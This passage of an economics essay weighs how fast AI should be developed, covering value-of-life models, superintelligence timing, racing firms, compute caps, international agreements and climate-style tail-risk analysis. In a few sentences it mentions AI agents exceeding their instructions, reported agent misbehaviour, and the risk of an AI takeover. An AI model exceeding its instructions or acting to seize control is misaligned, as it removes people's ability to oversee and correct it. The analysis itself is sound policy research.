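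Small changes to the inputs can change the answer when the choice is close. Jones's second paper puts average yearly consumption at $56,000 instead of $40,000, which lowers the value of a year of life from 6 times that consumption to about 4.5 times. With the lower value and logarithmic utility, his first model implies that society should run AI with a 2 percent yearly risk for five years, instead of never starting. Raising the value of a life to $11.8 million, the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, brings the ratio back up to 5.3, and the model again implies that society should never start.

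Jones's models treat the certain death of a tenth of humanity as exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because either way each person has a 10 percent chance of dying. He ignores that a worker who takes a dangerous job expects their family to outlive them, whereas extinction would kill the family too. He accepts that many people would disagree and might want stricter limits.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why people might consider human extinction worse than their own death alone. A completely selfish person has no reason to care whether others die too. Someone who cares about their descendants does, because having children can partly make up for their own mortality, while nothing makes up for extinction.

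How many people think extinction is uniquely bad depends on how the question is put. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of respondents judged it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50 percent among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent among those asked to suppose that future lives would be much better than ours. Estimates of the value of life based on wages can't settle this disagreement.

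Growiec and Prettner also argue for a gloomier conclusion, that a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it. The same risk that discourages saving makes any future benefit worth less, by about a third over 20 years if the yearly risk is 2 percent. Their argument holds for risk that prevention can't remove. But in Jones's spending model, a higher risk calls for more spending, because the spending removes a share of whatever risk there is.

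### One planner for eight billion people

Jones's model assumes that everyone consumes the same amount and that one decision applies to the whole world. In reality, consumption varies, so people would disagree about how much risk to accept even if they agreed on the facts. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 percent, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. The world's poor have the most to gain from growth, so a pause that benefits rich Americans could leave poor people worse off on balance.

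That comparison assumes AI makes everyone richer at the same rate. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32 percent while workers' total income hardly changes. A worker who gains no income from AI should accept no risk from it unless it improves their health.

In practice a few executives and politicians will probably decide how fast to develop AI. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks, and competition may also make them feel they have no choice. A company collects the profits from a new model but bears only a tiny part of the loss if everyone dies, so it will want to go faster than Jones's planner would. Jones suggests that governments might tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. His planner can also stop AI everywhere at once, whereas a government that stops it at home is still exposed to what its rivals build.

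### Paying for safety and slowing down

Willingness to pay sets an upper limit on how much to spend on safety. Knowing that Americans should pay up to $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk doesn't show that a pause would avoid it, or would be the cheapest way to do so.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of policies that includes safety research but no limits on AI development. They mention slowing down dangerous technologies, even those with very small risks, as an example of what a government might do if it cared overwhelmingly about future generations. They think voters would reject such a policy because people alive today would miss out on cures and other products.

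Their method could still support a slowdown in some cases. By their low estimates, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans. A one-year delay to AI's benefits that cut the risk by that much would be worthwhile if output later caught up, because it would cost $1.3 trillion, but not if output never caught up, because it would then cost $21 trillion.

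Large enough spending on AI safety would also slow AI development. One percent of GDP is eight times what Anthropic currently spends on compute in a year, and nobody could spend that much on safety without taking chips and researchers away from capability work. Lashkari doubts that paying for safety can be separated from slowing development even at a smaller scale, because most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how companies develop AI.

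In Jones's first model, slowing AI progress has no benefit by itself. Suppose a rule halves the speed of progress, so that consumption grows by 5 percent a year instead of 10 and the yearly risk falls from 1 percent to 0.5. The ratio g/d is still 10, so society stops at the same level of wealth and runs the same total risk, but takes twice as long to get there. A slowdown helps only if it makes each step of progress less dangerous, for instance because researchers have more time to understand one model before they build the next. The value of a slowdown depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. Jones's first paper doesn't include safety productivity, and in the second he has to guess it.

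## Models of when to slow down, by how much, and against which rivals

People are still finding out how dangerous AI is, and the best speed of AI development depends on how they find out. Jones's model leaves this out because its planner knows the danger from the start and only has to decide when to stop.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Suppose a new technology would bring $100 billion a year in benefits if everyone used it, but has a 10 percent chance of doing $2 trillion of irreversible damage. If scientists will know within a year whether it is harmful, waiting is better than adopting it everywhere now, because waiting gives up $100 billion in benefits but avoids an expected loss of $200 billion.

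Now suppose that people can discover the damage only by using the technology. Waiting a year still costs $100 billion, but nobody learns anything from it. If a tenth of the economy tries the technology, the benefits are $10 billion and the expected damage is $20 billion. The expected net cost is therefore $10 billion, a small price for learning whether to adopt the technology.

Economic models differ on how fast to adopt a risky technology, according to a summary of two papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the technology's risks over time. Joshua Gans (2025) finds that learning from adoption itself generally favours faster adoption. Both could be right about different dangers from AI. People discover through use that AI agents exceed their instructions, and the damage so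 far has been limited. But society can't learn about an AI takeover this way, because a takeover couldn't be confined to a small part of the economy.

A regulator may not know whether learning by developing a technology matters more than learning by waiting. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that does both, and propose a speed limit that adapts as evidence arrives. According to Gan, this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning. Amodei's waiting period would be a crude version of it if regulators could lengthen or shorten the wait based on what they found.

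### How long people alive today should wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If everyone permanently had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence now, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

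(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. But this compares launching now with never launching, and it counts a year of life in the distant future as fully as next year. With a 3 percent discount rate, the limit falls to 44 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit without discounting would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In each year of waiting, about one person in 40 dies of ordinary causes and misses the benefits. If the current risk is 20 percent, another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points. The table shows how long it is best to wait, using Bostrom's death rates and assuming no discounting and a risk that shrinks by a fixed proportion each year.

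| Risk today | Shrinks 1% a year | Shrinks 10% a year | Shrinks 50% a year | Shrinks 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom finds the same pattern. The longest waits come when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, and most of them are under ten years. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and if it is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch.

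These answers are sensitive to the assumptions. For a 20 percent risk that shrinks by 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the later centuries of a very long life count for less. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the best wait would be 6.6 years even without discounting. So the case for hurrying is weaker if doctors could extend lives substantially with existing AI.

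People of different ages would also choose different launch dates. If the risk were 50 percent and shrank by 10 percent a year, someone with five years to live would want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the wait.

In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favors developing highly capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

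In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader called the calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, and expected people to quote it as an argument for speeding up. A reply defended it as one part of a more complex moral view. Bostrom introduces the paper by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also leaves out future generations, and including them could reverse the result. In 2003 he argued that if future people count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory, as long as they make extinction less likely.

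### Danger from time and danger from progress

In Bostrom's basic model, people die of ordinary causes during the wait. Waiting can also increase the chance of a catastrophe if the world is already in danger. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) separate the risk that builds up over time from the risk that comes with each advance. By Gan's account, they show that faster technological development can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology isn't safe.

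For example, suppose existing weapons and viruses carry a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year until somebody develops good defences. Suppose also that the advances needed to develop them carry a total risk of 5 percent, however fast they come. The combined risk is about 14 percent if the advances take 50 years and about 10 percent if they take 25.

An earlier paper by Aschenbrenner (2020), as Bostrom describes it, gives another reason for speed. People may now be advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this dangerous period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised the risk in the near term.

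This argument gives only weak support for hurrying AI if the standing danger comes from other technologies, because that danger is about 0.07 percentage points a year, judging by the LEAP experts' answers. The argument is stronger if existing AI models are dangerous to keep running, and weaker if rushing makes each advance more dangerous because people have had less time to study the last one.

### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

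Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single path along which society can only go faster or slower. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also lets a company choose how much effort to put into safety. The model covers the period from when AI can do all of a company's software engineering to when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually every mental task, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

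The company divides its compute among capability research (50 percent at full speed), safety research (5 percent) and customers (45 percent). Its total compute doubles every six months. Better models also speed up research, so the company covers the second half of the distance in about three months.

Having a powerful model in use carries a hazard every month, so this danger grows with time. Training a stronger model carries a hazard for each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

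hazard per month = (hazard from time + hazard from progress) × e^(−S)

Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. The knowledge lasts, so studying today's model also makes later ones safer.

Gan takes the risk at full speed, 75 percent, from the AI Futures Project. To add up the danger from different months, he converts this probability into cumulative hazard:

H = −ln(1 − 0.75) = 1.386

Hazards add, but probabilities don't. Halving the cumulative hazard to 0.693 lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent.

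The model also needs a figure for safety productivity, which nobody has measured. Gan infers it from the Project's risk-ceiling example, in which regulation lowers the risk to about 40 percent. He treats this regulation as an initial 12-month pause during which safety research continues. For the risk to fall that far, each month of safety research at its usual share of compute must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

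We can't use the model to test whether safety research works, because its inputs assume that the research works well. The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan's calculations show what follows if those judgments are right.

He then asks whether a regulator could make two promises at once. The first is to cap the hazard at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent in total. The second is to delay no new capability by more than 12 months, roughly the time the Project thinks China would need to catch up if the United States stopped.

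Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve its hazard 5.8 times. Even with all its compute on safety, the company would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, but it must also develop the model in that time. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

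### Learning first, then developing

Gan proposes a policy that can keep both promises if safety productivity is at least 69 percent of his fitted figure. The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so capability research that would have taken 50 percent of its compute takes 12.5 percent, and the rest goes to safety.

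| | Full speed | Minimum productivity for this policy | Fitted productivity, cheapest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research before development resumes | None | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Risk of catastrophe | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| Customer services lost over two years | None | All | About half |
| Customer services lost over five years | None | 13% | 4.1% |

At the fitted productivity, the company can return to development sooner and leave 39 percent of its compute for customers. If it followed the stricter policy anyway, the risk would fall to 2 percent.

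The five-year percentages make the cost look small because compute grows so quickly that the first two years account for only about 7 percent of the services customers would receive over five years. Under the stricter policy, customers would get nothing for 30 months. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would owe about $100 billion for compute over that time, with no customer revenue to pay for it. The calculation also leaves out the disruption to businesses that already depend on AI.

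The benefit depends on the original risk. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent and the ceiling were lowered in proportion, the strict policy would cut the risk to about 0.3 percent. The policy would then remove less than 5 percentage points of risk instead of 67, for the same loss of services.

A ceiling on the hazard would not by itself keep the total risk low, since a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's policy leads to a much lower chance because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

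If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and forcing researchers to use models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points.

Gan's main scenario favors pausing early, contrary to Bostrom's advice to pause late. A 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety works best at the very beginning, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, but safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month, and the first model is fairly safe to keep running during the pause. Starting such a pause after about month 17 would increase the risk.

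A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If productivity triples by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to pause is month 9. The risk is then 27 percent instead of 30, so choosing the best month makes little difference. The AI Futures Project expects more benefit from late delays, because it thinks highly capable AI could help with alignment. It criticises a constant limit on research compute because most of the extra time would come while models are still relatively weak.

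### Whether customers or research should give up compute

In his companion paper, Gan considers a company that has already raised safety research from 5 to about 15 percent of its compute by diverting chips from serving customers. It can take the next chips for safety research from serving customers or from capability research.

Taking the chips from capability research lowers the hazard by 25 percent more, because safety researchers also get more time before each new capability arrives. But customers then wait longer both for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it is finished.

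Customers lose less from giving up compute now than from finishing late if all those chips can serve them afterward, but if none can, the compute should come from capability research. The two options break even when customers would receive 63.5 percent of all compute after development ends.

The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute. Halving a very large research budget slows progress by much less than half, so the delay costs little. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. That favours taking chips from research, although not all of the 73 percent is capability research.

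Under a modest version of the customer-funded policy, customers lose about two months' worth of services. Front-loading the extra safety research cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower. A year's pause reduces the risk much more, but this policy doesn't delay any new models, so the country loses no ground to its rivals.

### How much of its lead the US can afford to lose

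The AI Futures Project estimates that American AI is four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Epoch AI, an average gap of seven months since 2023. The Project thinks China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms. Scher and colleagues suggest six months for the nearest Chinese company.

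Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, explains how the ninefold American lead in compute over China could limit what the US would lose by slowing down. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore slow down for a while and catch up later. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many copies of them across its economy and armed forces.

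Parrack also doubts that a slowdown would lose companies much time. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to secure their models against theft.

The stricter the limit, the less of its compute advantage the US would keep. Suppose the US has nine units of compute to China's one, and China spends half of its unit on capability research. Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap would leave American companies 1.35 units for such research, nearly three times China's 0.5. The AI Futures Project's 5 percent cap would leave them 0.45, slightly less than China. The US could keep its lead under the 15 percent cap but might gradually lose it under the 5 percent cap.

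One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project, not 3.5 times. By Parrack's conversion, each company's research would be only about 1.35 times as fast as the Chinese project's.

Export controls might also fail, which would let China buy the chips it lacks. A slowdown could make this more likely if chipmakers lost orders at home and pressed harder to sell abroad. The US might also fall behind by accident. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, but they would have to notice in time. They can test the models that Chinese companies release, but not the ones those companies keep private.

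None of these estimates includes what Americans would lose if China led. Suppose a year's delay makes a Chinese lead 20 percentage points more likely, and that such a lead would be half as bad as a catastrophe. The delay would then do as much harm as a 10-point increase in the risk of catastrophe. Gan's strict policy would still be worthwhile if the original risk were 75 percent, because it would remove 67 points, but not if the original risk were 5 percent, because it could remove at most 5.

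### Why companies race even when they would rather not

Companies also have rivals at home. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Each firm wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As more firms compete, each shifts resources from safety to speed. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

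Racing can be rational even when every firm expects to lose from it. Suppose ten firms are racing, with a 40 percent chance that one of them wins $300 billion and a 60 percent chance of a disaster that costs each firm $100 billion. On average, each firm expects to gain $12 billion from the prize and lose $60 billion from the disaster. If one firm drops out and the danger stays about the same, it still expects to lose $60 billion but gives up the $12 billion. Dziuda writes in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

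In the model, limiting the number of firms could reduce the danger, though customers would probably pay higher prices. Restricting compute has mixed effects. When only a few firms compete, giving each more resources can make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A firm that credibly commits to going slowly can also persuade its rivals to slow down, and a cautious government project might do the same.

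*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three racing companies would take 18 months to get through the dangerous period, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If one rule bound them all and served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. The estimate counts only the companies' own losses from a catastrophe, so the public might want them to go even more slowly.

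Companies race partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates, and partly because each wants to beat the others. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for first place, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. He has no direct evidence of how strongly companies respond to that contest, so he assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to match that figure.

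If only one company slowed down, its rivals would slow down too, but by less, and the risk would fall much less than under a common rule. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety would cut the risk only to about 54 percent, because the companies would still be racing. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence requires safety audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in this model it doesn't slow the race either.

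### When rivals can restrain each other

Companies may not always need a government to slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety.

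If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can develop AI no faster than safety work allows, because each knows that the other will race to catch up if it pulls ahead. When the danger is moderate, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race, and safety improves if they slow to half their top speed, which cuts profit growth to 10 percent. Both firms are better off slowing down together than racing if racing carries a disaster risk above about 10 percent a year. Jones's planner, who values a year of life at six years of consumption, would give up the same 10 points of growth to avoid a yearly risk of only 1.7 percent. Firms that care only about profits would therefore slow down much later than the public would like.

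Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can develop a model in secret for months, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators in every company could therefore help slow the race, as well as find dangerous models, if the evaluators could tell rivals how far along each company was.

Whether firms stop also depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but can't restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop at a predictable point. If the news travels too slowly, they may never stop, and disaster eventually becomes certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic that will race whatever happens.

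Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. When firms have moderate trust in each other, somewhat faster detection can tempt each of them to keep going until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. Firms in the model can't resume development, but a real company could restart if its rival kept going.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a further problem for agreements between countries. If compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. If research capacity doubles every year, as Gan assumes, a secret advance that would take 12 months at the start of a pause would take about 7 months after one year and 4 months after two, leaving inspectors less time to catch it.

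Countries could slow this clock by limiting the number of chips as well as their use, but customers would lose services they would keep if only research were limited. Joint safety research would also help, by making the agreement more valuable to both sides. The AI Futures Project also worries about what happens if an agreement collapses and everyone suddenly turns their spare compute to research. Its international plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Carrying out that threat would be extremely expensive, because the data centres that train new models also serve the customers of existing ones.

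## Fat tails and integrated assessment: when averaging over disasters breaks down

Gan's models track the danger from AI month by month, but the only part of the economy they include is a few companies and their customers. Climate economists have worked since the 1970s on a similar problem, how to connect a physical danger to the economy. They use integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the physical process with one of the whole economy, to value policies that affect both.

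### From a tonne of carbon to a sum of money

William Nordhaus of Yale, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work, built the best-known climate models. In them, economic activity releases carbon dioxide, which builds up in the atmosphere and warms the planet. The amount of warming depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual temperature rise from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A "damage function" converts the warming into lost output, which leaves people less to consume and invest. A computer then searches for the emissions cuts that maximize people's total discounted wellbeing. The models also give the social cost of carbon, which Econlib's *William D. Nordhaus* defines as the net cost to society of additional carbon.

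The damage function is the weakest part. Weitzman (2009) explains in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that most modellers multiply consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming in degrees. They choose *a* to fit an assumed loss at 2 or 3 degrees, then use the same formula for much higher temperatures. Weitzman prefers e^(−bT²), which fits small amounts of warming just as well. The table shows the share of consumption lost under each formula if 2.5 degrees of warming costs 2 percent.

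| Warming | Usual formula | Weitzman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 2% | 2% |
| 5°C | 8% | 8% |
| 10°C | 25% | 28% |
| 20°C | 57% | 73% |

Weitzman thinks that warming of 10 to 20 degrees would effectively destroy the planet as we know it. But if consumption grew by 2 percent a year for 200 years and the world then warmed by 20 degrees, the usual formula for climate damage implies that people would still be 23 times as rich as they are today. No data contradict this estimate, because nobody has observed an economy at such temperatures.

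### What GATE does

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies the same approach to AI. Its first part converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second part converts effective compute into automation. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The third part combines people, AI and other capital to produce output, some of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest to maximise the present value of consumption.

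GATE is a tool for exploring scenarios, so its results depend on what the user puts in. Automation raises output, which funds more investment in AI, and this loop can make growth accelerate. How abruptly this happens depends mainly on the gap between the compute needed to start automating work and the compute needed to finish. Tasks that AI can't yet do and inputs in fixed supply, such as land, limit growth. Uncertainty about AI's abilities tends to reduce investment. Epoch AI warns that the model may understate growth because it leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, and that it may overstate the speed of automation because it ignores shortages of training data.

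Users of GATE can cap the size of training runs or tax chips and see how much later automation arrives. But the model's planner maximizes a total that depends only on consumption, and the planner's problem includes no chance of catastrophe. Because the planner has already chosen the best available path, a cap can only lower that total or leave it unchanged. GATE can therefore estimate the cost of a slowdown but can't show any benefit, just as any carbon tax would look wasteful in a climate model without warming.

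A modeller could fix this by multiplying each year's wellbeing by the chance that people are still alive. That would require a formula linking AI capabilities to the catastrophe hazard, the AI equivalent of a damage function. Gan's models contain such a formula, but its scale comes from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent.

### Arbitrary assumptions, hidden or open

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks that even the climate models, with decades of physics behind them, are "close to useless" for choosing policies. In *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2013), he argues that modellers arbitrarily choose some inputs, such as the discount rate, that have huge effects on the results. He also argues that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that we can learn nothing from the models about catastrophic outcomes, which matter most. He thinks the models give a false impression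 of precision, and has since proposed replacing their estimates with the combined opinion of a panel of experts.

The best defence of the models is that other people can change the assumptions and run them again. Nobody can do this with a panel of experts, because the experts' assumptions are unstated. The economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson reran Nordhaus's model with a different assumption, as Weitzman describes in a second paper. Nordhaus had assumed that people could make up for a hotter world fairly easily by consuming more. When Sterner and Persson made consumption a poorer substitute for a stable climate, the optimal cuts in emissions became much deeper.

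Rerunning a model with a different assumption can show that the assumption matters, but not which version is right. Economists will be able to check some of GATE's assumptions by comparing its predictions for compute and automation with what happens, but they can't test a formula for the chance of extinction this way. An integrated assessment model of AI would therefore be most useful for comparing the costs of different restrictions, such as a cap and a lag, and least useful for deciding whether to restrict AI at all.

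### Averages that never settle

Weitzman goes further than Pindyck in his main argument. He claims that averaging sometimes breaks down because the possible losses have a fat tail, which means that their probability falls so slowly as they get larger that extreme outcomes can dominate the average. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average person. The death tolls of wars have a much fatter tail, since the worst wars have killed many thousands of times as many people as a typical war.

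Suppose a disaster costs at least $1 billion, and the probability density of a loss of x billion dollars is 1/x². The chance of losing more than $10 billion is then 1 in 10, and the chance of losing more than $100 billion is 1 in 100. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute this much to the average, in billions of dollars:

∫ x × (1/x²) dx = ln 10 = 2.3

Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are ten times as large but a tenth as likely, so they add another 2.3 to the average. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average has no limit. To get a finite average, someone has to choose a cut-off and leave out all losses above it. The table shows the resulting averages for three different tails, in billions of dollars.

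| Density falls as | Cut-off at $1 trillion | At $1,000 trillion | At $1 million trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/x² | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| 1/x^1.5 | 31 | 999 | 31,600 |

With the thinnest of these tails, the cut-off makes no difference to the average. With the middle one, raising the cut-off a millionfold only triples the average. With the fattest, the average depends almost entirely on the cut-off. Extreme losses are rare, so it is hard to tell from data which tail is right.

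Computer simulations can hide the problem. If a program draws 1,000 losses at random from the middle distribution, there is a 0.1 percent chance that any of them exceeds $1,000 trillion. Nearly every run will miss those losses and produce an average that looks reasonable. Weitzman thinks simulations of climate policy are misleading for this reason.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows how a fat tail can arise from ignorance alone. It concerns the value today of a guaranteed dollar in the future, which is worth more if people turn out to be poor. With risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth. If c is future consumption as a multiple of today's, η is risk aversion and β is the discount for time, the dollar's value today is the average of

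β × c^(−η)

If the logarithm of c follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the average is finite, because as outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than the dollar's value rises.

In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be larger than their estimate. To account for this, they average over all the bell curves that could have produced the data. The result is a curve called Student's t, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. The chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations below the average is 1 in 3.5 million on a bell curve, but about 1 in 2,700 on the Student's t curve for ten observations.

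Each equal step down the tail multiplies the value of the dollar by the same factor, but under Student's t it reduces the probability by a smaller proportion than the step before. Eventually the dollar's value rises faster than the probability falls, and the average becomes infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them prevents this. The result holds for any positive level of risk aversion.

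Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below a floor. He ties the floor to the value people place on survival, much as economists infer the value of a statistical life. The table uses his formula with risk aversion of 2. The first row takes the value of 6 from Jones's models, which use the same formula for wellbeing.

| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Value of an extra dollar at the floor | Consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% chance of the end |
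|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | $49 | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | $10,000 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $1 million | 83% |

Weitzman values an individual's life at roughly 100 times consumption and thinks the multiple for civilisation is presumably much higher. Part of the gap between his figure and Jones's comes from accounting, because Jones spreads the value of a life over its remaining 40 years. But nobody knows the right multiple for civilisation, and the last column depends almost entirely on it.

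### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that economists should choose their probability distributions more carefully, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that Weitzman's formula, without a floor, makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Society would then pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in a number with a million zeros. No society would do this, so the formula must be wrong for extreme poverty.

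He also argues that a tail has to be very fat to cause trouble. To see how fat real tails are, he collected data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked at ten-year periods in which output per person fell by at least 15 percent. The chance of output falling to a fraction c of its earlier level was roughly proportional to c^4.2, so a fall to a quarter was about 18 times less likely than a fall to a half. For falls of more than 70 percent, the exponent was only 2.36, meaning a fatter tail.

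Nordhaus concludes that these tails are too thin for the theorem to apply, but his test seems too lenient. He uses the level of risk aversion at which average wellbeing becomes infinite, which is the exponent plus one. The theorem is about the average value of an extra dollar, which becomes infinite once risk aversion reaches the exponent itself. For the worst disasters, this lowers the threshold from about 3.4 to 2.4. With a standard error of 0.75, the data can't rule out a threshold below 2, the level of risk aversion Weitzman uses. These countries could also trade with the rest of the world and receive its help, which would be impossible in a global disaster.

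Nordhaus's stronger point is that rare disasters matter for policy only if including them changes the best choice. He imagines officials deciding how far from a fault line to allow building. They settle on 100 metres based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. If the answer stays near 100 metres when they include rarer earthquakes, the tail doesn't matter. If it keeps rising, to 200, 400, 1,000 metres and beyond, there is no best rule. But an infinite expected loss doesn't always lead to this. For example, if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they would do the same damage under every policy and wouldn't affect which one is best.

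Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the world by more than about 12 degrees. With that limit, the average is finite.

Weitzman (2009) had already answered the first version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agreed that economists can easily remove the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption or cutting off the tail, but the result then depends on the minimum or cutoff they choose. Nordhaus's limit of 12 degrees is one such cutoff. It has better evidence behind it than most, but it limits only the temperature, and the damage at 12 degrees is still a guess.

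Nordhaus had also suggested that people could wait, learn how bad the problem was and then change course. Weitzman replied that about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the air after a century, and about 20 percent after a thousand years, so people might learn too late. He still supported cost-benefit analysis, but thought economists should try many assumptions about extreme outcomes, trust the conclusions that hold up across them, and admit it when none do.

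### Does the theorem apply to AI?

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible disasters comparable to the worst climate change, though climate change worried him most. He was less worried about asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth, and about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. Neither reassurance applies to advanced AI, because it has no track record and nothing in nature resembles it.

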